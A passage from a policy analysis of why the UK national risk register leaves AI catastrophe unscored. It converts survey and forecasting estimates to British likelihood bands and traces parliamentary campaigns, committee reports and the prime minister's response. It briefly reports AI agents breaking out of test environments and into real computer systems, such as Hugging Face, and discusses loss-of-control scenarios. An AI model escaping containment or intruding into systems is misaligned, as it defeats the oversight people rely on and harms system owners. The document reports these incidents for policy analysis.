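Other experts gave much higher figures for a looser definition of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing them each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to reflect their uncertainty about its severity. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design or self-replication, they gave catastrophic harm within five years an average probability of 21.5%. The catastrophic level included more than a million deaths, a loss of more than US$100 billion, or civilisation-scale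 damage to democracy or privacy. With practical, cost-effective safeguards in place, the average fell to 12%.

People with government experience are also worried. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 American national security professionals between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Of all respondents, 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most gave lower estimates, typically between 1% and 5%.

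The same professionals gave a median probability of 33% that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. The Institute for Security and Technology's web summary, *AI and the Future of National Security*, wrongly reports that 33% of respondents expected this to happen.

The sample was not representative. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and asked participants to suggest others, which may have attracted people already concerned about AI. The project's funder, the Future of Life Institute, has also called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

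The highest extinction estimate cited here is the personal view of Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 he put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, as reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He knows the technology well, but no panel checked his estimate.

### The estimates on the British scale

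British officials assess non-malicious risks over five years. If the yearly risk stays constant, an event with a chance P of happening within T years has a chance of 1 − (1 − P)^(5/T) of happening within five. The tournament ended about 78 years before the end of 2100, so the AI experts' 12% becomes 1 − 0.88^(5/78), or 0.82%, and the superforecasters' 2.13% becomes 0.14%.

The table applies the same formula to the other estimates, taking "by 2030" to mean the end of that year.

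| Source of estimate | Outcome | Original estimate | Chance over five years | UK likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies | 2.13% by 2100 | 0.14% | 1 |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies | 12% by 2100 | 0.82% | 2 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% in 100 years | 0.26% | 2 |
| AI experts, 2025 | A million deaths, a US$100 billion loss or similar | 21.5% in five years | 21.5% | 4 |
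| FRI panel, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of humanity dies | 0.08% by 2030 | 0.09% | 1 |
| FRI panel, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of humanity dies | 1% by 2030 | 1.1% | 3 |
| Security professionals, 2026 | Over 10 million deaths | Typically 1–5% before 2050 | 0.2–1.1% | 2, or just into 3 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction | Over 10% in ten years | Over 5.1% | 4 |

Nearly all these outcomes would score 5 for impact, even though officials count mainly domestic harm. If 10 million deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, more than 80,000 would be in the UK, and the top impact band starts at just over 1,000 deaths. The 2025 survey's financial threshold is the exception, because a US$100 billion loss could fall almost entirely on other countries.

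Hubinger's estimate and the 21.5% figure would put AI in the same square as a pandemic. The superforecasters' estimate would put it beside a civil nuclear accident. The professionals' 33% estimate for loss of control becomes 18% over five years, which also gives a likelihood score of 4. It has no impact score because the survey didn't specify a level of harm for that outcome.

The matrix's lowest likelihood band covers everything under 0.2%, so a low probability cannot explain AI's absence. An older version of the British method, described in a document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, was stricter, though. To qualify, a risk generally needed a chance of at least 1 in 100,000 in the coming year, or other credible evidence. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% by 2030 is about 1.2 in 100,000 a year, just above that threshold. The superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave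 0.001%, which would be well below it.

Even the less worried forecasters thought AI risk deserved attention. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

### Why a constant yearly risk misleads

The conversion assumes that the annual risk from AI is the same this year as it will be in 2090, which almost none of the forecasters believed. On that assumption, the tournament experts' 12% by 2100 would imply about 1.3% by 2030, but they gave 0.35%. The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 would imply 0.23% by 2030, about 23 times the figure they gave.

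The formula then understates the risk in later decades. The experts' median estimates for 2030 and 2050 imply an average chance of about 1.2% in each five-year period between those dates, enough for a likelihood score of 3. A register covering the five years from 2022 would have missed most of the risk the experts estimated, while one published in the 2030s would include much more of it.

The same problem affects Hubinger's estimate. He considers the risk from existing models low but worries that AI might soon develop and improve itself, according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026). If his ten-year risk were exactly 10% and three-quarters of it fell in the second half of the decade, the chance in the first five years would be 2.5%, and the likelihood score would drop from 4 to 3.

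Assumptions about the pace of AI progress matter just as much. The 2026 panel's estimates of 0.08% and 1% each assume a particular scenario, so neither is an overall forecast. If those were the only two possible scenarios, a 13% chance of rapid progress would bring the weighted average to about 0.2%, the bottom of the second likelihood band.

### Different questions about different disasters

Much of the apparent gap between official rankings and forecasts exists because they cover different events. After the tournament, for example, superforecasters put the chance of pathogens killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 1% for natural pathogens and 0.8% for engineered ones. The combined 1.8% is about 0.12% over five years, which would give a pandemic a likelihood score of 1.

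British officials give pandemics a likelihood score of 4 because they assess a milder and more likely disaster than the superforecasters do, one in which up to half the population falls ill. The superforecasters' figure is therefore not a reason to leave pandemics out of the register. A fair comparison for AI would likewise start with an event less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity.

In FRI's 2026 panel, the median expert saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave a higher estimate than experts this time, at 70%, while the general public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters most often expected the cause to be an AI error in critical infrastructure or a cyber attack, which are kinds of emergency that registers already cover.

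The experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would come by 2031. Multiplying 62% by 25% gives about 16%, which would be a likelihood score of 4. Fifty deaths would score 3 on the British scale for fatalities. However, the experts were asked about events anywhere in the world. If a tenth of them struck Britain, a share invented for illustration, the likelihood would be about 1.6%, for a score of 3. Some of these events would also already be in the register as cyber attacks.

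The forecasts also suggest a different order of dangers from the official rankings. In 2022, superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons as the most likely cause of a global catastrophe by 2100, at 4%, followed by AI and then pathogens. The UK's matrix, by contrast, puts a pandemic above a nuclear exchange abroad. In the 2026 panel, the median expert attributed about 30% of this century's risk of global catastrophe to AI if progress is slow, and about two-thirds if it is rapid. Rankings can differ because they use different periods and death thresholds, even when people agree about the dangers.

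These differences can explain why officials would give AI a low score, but not why they would leave it unscored, because they can choose their own AI scenario and estimate its likelihood over whatever period they use, as the Australian researchers tried to do.

### Could secrecy or politics explain it?

The UK government may have information that forecasters lack. It acknowledges that it leaves some highly sensitive areas out of the public register, and it has never published its separate AI risk register. A classified assessment could therefore contain an AI score, but the lack of a public score is weak evidence that one exists, because the rule on chronic risks already explains the omission.

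There is also little sign that secret evidence is reassuring. Many of the 111 American professionals had held jobs in defence, intelligence or the White House, and 40% of respondents still put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing 10 million people by 2050 at 5% or more. This is weak evidence about Britain, because the sample was American and former officials may not have seen recent intelligence. The companies that build advanced models hold much of the best information about them.

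Political caution is harder to test. Once ministers publish a probability, people will ask why they tolerate it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked their respondents how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. About 35% set the limit below 1%, 26% set it at 5% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name a figure. Of the 56 who gave concrete answers about both the risk and the limit, 61% placed the risk in the same range as their limit or in a higher range.

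No document shows that British ministers suppressed an AI score to avoid that argument, though a government could reasonably want to. The rule on chronic risks also covers antimicrobial resistance and organised crime, so it does not look like special treatment of AI.

### Should governments trust the numbers?

The best argument for leaving these figures out is that nobody knows how to make them reliable. The tournament's forecasters did poorly on AI even over three years. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

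This does not prove the experts right about catastrophe. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 short-range questions with known answers, which covered all subjects. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute also found no significant link between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk. Ministers therefore cannot use short-range accuracy to decide whose estimate for 2100 to adopt.

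Specialists may also have chosen their field because they were worried, which could raise their estimates. Participants in the 2025 survey rated only the risks they said they knew about, which may have raised the figures further. The survey's researchers warn that its percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. If an official copied 21.5% into a register, it would look as well supported as a flood estimate based on decades of river records.

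Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* reflects this preference for records by having hazard experts set likelihoods from historical data and then refine them in discussion. The British guidance in the inquiry document was looser. It required a worst-case scenario to be based on appropriate background information, such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent.

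Expert and forecaster estimates of AI risk are subjective, but governments already rely on expert judgement when they lack historical records. British officials, for example, score the likelihood that an unfamiliar group will attack within two years, even though that estimate is also subjective.

The comparison has limits because the evidence is better for some risks than for others. Intelligence agencies can watch a known group buy chemicals or recruit members, and they can study past attacks. Forecasters who estimate the chance of extinction by 2100 have no equivalent evidence, so officials are right to give those figures little weight. The evidence for smaller AI emergencies is better, because assessors can use model tests, reports of agents breaking out of test environments and the history of computer failures.

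The forecasters' mistakes are also a poor reason to assume the risk is low, because on AI they mostly erred by underestimating progress. One group of superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When asked after the tournament to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, they put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%. If they expected such AI too late, their original estimates of the danger were probably too low.

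## Who has pressed governments to rank AI higher, and what came of it?

Most of the British politicians and campaigners who warned about AI wanted a new law rather than an AI entry in the national risk register. The few who asked for a change to the register have not secured an AI entry. The government started planning publicly for AI emergencies in September 2026, after AI agents broke into real computer systems, and ministers cited those incidents as a reason to act.

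### Two requests to change the register

Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, made the most direct request when he asked in February 2026 whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister, Dan Jarvis, neither agreed nor refused. He pointed to the Chronic Risks Analysis, which leaves out loss of control, and to the technology department's unpublished AI risk register, which includes it. Officials therefore already had such scenarios, but the new edition, published less than five months later, did not include one.

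In April 2026, four MPs from four parties asked for a different addition to the register, covering risks from Britain's lack of "digital sovereignty", or control over the technology it depends on (Berry, *Calling for changes to the national risk register*, 2026). They wrote to the Cabinet Office minister in charge, the chair of the Commons science committee and the chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which includes both MPs and peers. It is unclear whether either committee took up the request.

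The July edition did add entries on digital resilience failure and disruption to data infrastructure, which cover some of the same ground. The letter is unlikely to have prompted them, because it arrived less than three months before publication and officials based the digital resilience entry on the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

### Campaigns for a law

The group ControlAI runs the largest campaign. It wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than humans, and says it has briefed more than 150 British parliamentarians and the prime minister's office since November 2024. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 lawmakers supported its campaign for formal recognition of superintelligence as a threat to national and global security.

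ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. It supports this demand by describing superintelligence as a danger to national security, but it does not ask for an entry in the risk register.

The signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. Browne helped lead a group that argued superintelligent AI could be the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

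*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment on an effective-charity forum, counts 125 supporters after 16 months, or about 94 a year. That is fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses. The assessment compares this recruitment rate with those of eight other British campaigns and finds that only two recruited as quickly, including Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which called for a climate law that Parliament passed in 2008. But recruitment speed does not show whether ministers changed their plans, and the assessment does not cover ControlAI's work with the government.

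Ministers' replies changed slowly at first. In December 2025 the government maintained that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a minister accepted that some experts expected human-level AI by 2030 and warned that without a shared scientific understanding, governments could underreact or hold back innovation unnecessarily. Two weeks later, according to Westminster Brief, a peer reminded the government of its promise to consult and legislate on superintelligence.

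By September, some lawmakers were proposing to go further and ban the development of superintelligent AI in the UK, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Another group, PauseAI UK (2026), helped organise a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025. It also coordinated a letter from more than 60 politicians about the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI companies made in 2024. In January 2026 it gave evidence on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and drew attention to the risks of autonomous systems. Nine months later the government promised to consider loss of control under the same bill, but there is no evidence that the submission prompted this.

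### What parliamentary committees asked for

The House of Lords set up a National Resilience Committee to examine how well the country could cope with emergencies. On 16 July 2026, two days after the new register appeared, the committee questioned the security minister, Angela Eagle (House of Lords National Resilience Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Baroness Northover asked how the government was dealing with cyber risks that AI made worse, including attacks that set off several emergencies. Eagle replied that businesses should get basic security right, and said AISI was working on the threat from Anthropic's AI. Neither raised the possibility of an AI system acting without instructions.

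Eagle also told the committee that the government would hold an exercise in 2027 to practise for an attack on the UK. In 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had asked for regular exercises with the leading AI companies. The 2027 exercise could include them, but Eagle did not say that it would.

*Are we ready?*, a report published by the House of Lords National Resilience Committee on 16 November, called the government apparently complacent and the country underprepared. It objected that most plans deal with one emergency at a time, although several could happen together. The summary quotes the head of MI5 as saying that AI was "supercharging" dangers from cyber attacks to biological weapons. The government itself views AI this way, as an amplifier of existing risks.

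The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) mainly proposes a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, legal status for local resilience forums and regular stress tests across industries. Eagle had argued against such a minister in July because she thought it useful for one person to oversee both security and resilience.

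On 13 October, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from four AI companies and AISI (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). In its November report, the committee called for a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and identified ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment.

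None of the ten is about AI's place in the risk register. The closest is the lack of an agreed definition of acceptable harm. The committee argued that the government, answerable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. A score in the register could inform that decision by showing how likely a disaster is and how much damage it might do, but ministers would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

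### The prime minister's evidence

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of Commons committee chairs that regularly questions the prime minister. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked how Burnham would strengthen defences against AI-assisted attacks and against AI systems that advance faster than people can make them safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

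Burnham read from the letter that AISI had sent him the day before. It warned, with a good deal of uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He then proposed four principles for an international agreement:

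- people must keep control of AI, notice when it goes wrong and be able to intervene
- developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts must be able to check safety, possibly from inside the laboratories
- AI should serve good purposes, and developers should keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them

Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree on these ideas while Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027. He accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

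His domestic measures were mainly about cyber security. He asked for a rapid review of every department's defences after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he said AI tools had made possible, as Self reported in *Burnham* (2026). The government would also amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover public services. A review of government computers could reveal weaknesses that an uncontrolled agent would exploit, but it would not give hospitals or councils a scenario to plan for.

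In its letter, AISI warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration in AI might become available only once it was already under way, Self reports. If so, officials who wait for that evidence before writing a scenario for the register may have very little time to use it.

Ministers said much less in reply to a written question. On 19 November the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins, one of the four who had asked for digital sovereignty risks to be included in the register, asked whether Britain's G20 plans would cover the security of AI models, AI-assisted attacks and threats to infrastructure. The Foreign Office replied on 27 November, in an answer on the UK Parliament website, that it would publish its priorities after the Miami summit. Burnham announced his four principles three days later.

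### Pressure in other countries

A US Senate subcommittee on disaster management held a hearing on uncontrolled AI agents on 30 September 2026. The witnesses came from METR, Apollo Research, Georgetown University's law school and Dragos, an industrial cyber security company, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026). Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee's parent committee, co-sponsored the 2022 law that ordered the American comparison of catastrophic risks.

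Sixteen days after the hearing, American agencies published their guidance on incidents in which AI agents escape control. That is probably too little time for the testimony to have prompted the guidance's ten detailed practices, but officials may have been responding to the same summer incidents as the senators.

The next hearing will probably concern misuse. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that four major chatbots produced plans for attacks on crowds or the power grid. Carey reported in *GAO* (2026) that a senator now plans a hearing in January. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but Pinsent Masons thought it unlikely to succeed. Neither a hearing nor a ban would by itself bring forward the next official comparison of catastrophic risks, which the law does not require until 2033.

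ControlAI has taken its approach to other countries and says it has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in the US, the UK, Canada and Germany. The German version of its *Campaign Statement* calls for protection from superintelligence to be a national security priority. ControlAI also urges Canada to negotiate an international ban with compliance checks. In 2025, Australian researchers scored AI threats on the British scale, but Australia has no national risk assessment that officials could add the results to.

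### What changed the British government's position?

The order of events helps to rule out some explanations.

| Date | Pressure | Incidents and evidence | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | ControlAI starts contacting parliamentarians | – | Register names AI as a driver of chronic risks |
| February 2026 | Mohamed asks about loss of control | – | Minister says entries are under review |
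| July 2026 | ControlAI has more than 125 supporters | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | New register has no AI entry |
| September 2026 | Science committee asks about the incidents | Government describes the summer's incidents to Parliament | Minister announces money for incident response |
| October 2026 | Business committee holds its first hearing | – | Minister announces work on AI agents and the cyber bill |
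| November 2026 | Lords and Commons committees publish reports | Attack on the pensions department; AISI's letter | Burnham proposes four principles and orders a cyber review |

ControlAI very probably did not cause the register's reference to AI in January 2025, because its outreach had begun only a month or two earlier and officials had listed AI as a chronic risk since 2023. Its support in Parliament had reached 125 signatures by early May 2026, but the July edition still left AI off the matrix.

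There is better evidence that the incidents mattered. In his September statement, Narayan described what the agents had done, warned that safeguards might fall behind, and said this was why the government was "already acting". But some of that action may have been under way before the incidents. He did not say, for example, when ministers decided to spend the £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan.

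Parliamentary pressure probably affected the timing. The science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked in a House of Commons letter on 4 September whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough, and the government's statement followed three days later. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Byrne that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. The government announced its October measures the day before the business committee's hearing, so the testimony cannot have caused them, although ministers knew that a hearing was coming.

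At about the same time, Burnham, who became prime minister in July, moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office. He later told the Liaison Committee that his statement also drew on talks with the leading laboratories, where some people told him that governments needed to intervene. A campaigner, a committee chair and a company executive could all claim some influence over the result, but nobody outside government can separate their contributions without internal papers.

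Roger Hargreaves, the Cabinet Office official in charge of emergency planning, gave a simpler explanation for such changes when he told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in July that people can hear any number of warnings but change their minds only when they see an emergency. He was talking about businesses after the cyber attacks on Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer, but the CrowdStrike outage changed the register in much the same way.

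Campaigners may still have influenced what the government did once it decided to act. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had called for reporting of serious AI incidents a year before ministers began to consider it. A proposal that is already worked out can matter a great deal in a crisis, when officials have little time to write one.

### The case against an AI entry

One objection is that an entry would be symbolic. Ed de Minckwitz, a former Cabinet Office chief of staff who now works for a company that sells risk-management software, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that ministers can "note" a risk without acting on it (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). At the same session, Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, recalled that MI5 had once warned a prime minister of rising terrorism and no action had followed.

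The government's recent behaviour partly supports this objection, since it began preparing for incidents with AI agents without putting them in the register. But an entry would have practical effects, because it would assign the risk an owner and give local planners a scenario to work from. De Minckwitz's own remedy was to measure progress and publish the lessons of exercises, and Parliament could ask for the same on AI.

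Another worry is that planning for an AI disaster would take time away from more likely emergencies. Local forums have little money to spare. Eagle said that five of them were sharing £2.5 million in a pilot scheme. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Lords committee that businesses that hear about a specific threat tend to decide it is unlikely and stop there. He preferred to ask how they would keep their services going, whatever the cause of a disruption. Neville-Jones disagreed because she thought people needed a reason to prepare.

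McGuinness's approach would work well for keeping services going in an AI emergency, but not for stopping the agent, which is a job for specialists and the developer. The government could limit the extra work by giving local forums a variation on the digital failure scenario and leaving containment to AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre.

Sceptics also worry that official alarm about AI could help the biggest AI companies by justifying rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Those companies have access to ministers. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before he announced his principles. Onwurah complained of a conflict of interest when Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of a public research agency.

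A register entry is unlikely to protect these companies, because it places no duties on developers. New laws carry a greater risk of protecting them. Burnham's fourth principle, for example, could favour companies that keep their models private over those that let anyone download them. But the business committee also wants stronger liability rules, better whistleblower protection and a power to halt deployment, and the largest developers would have the most to lose from those.
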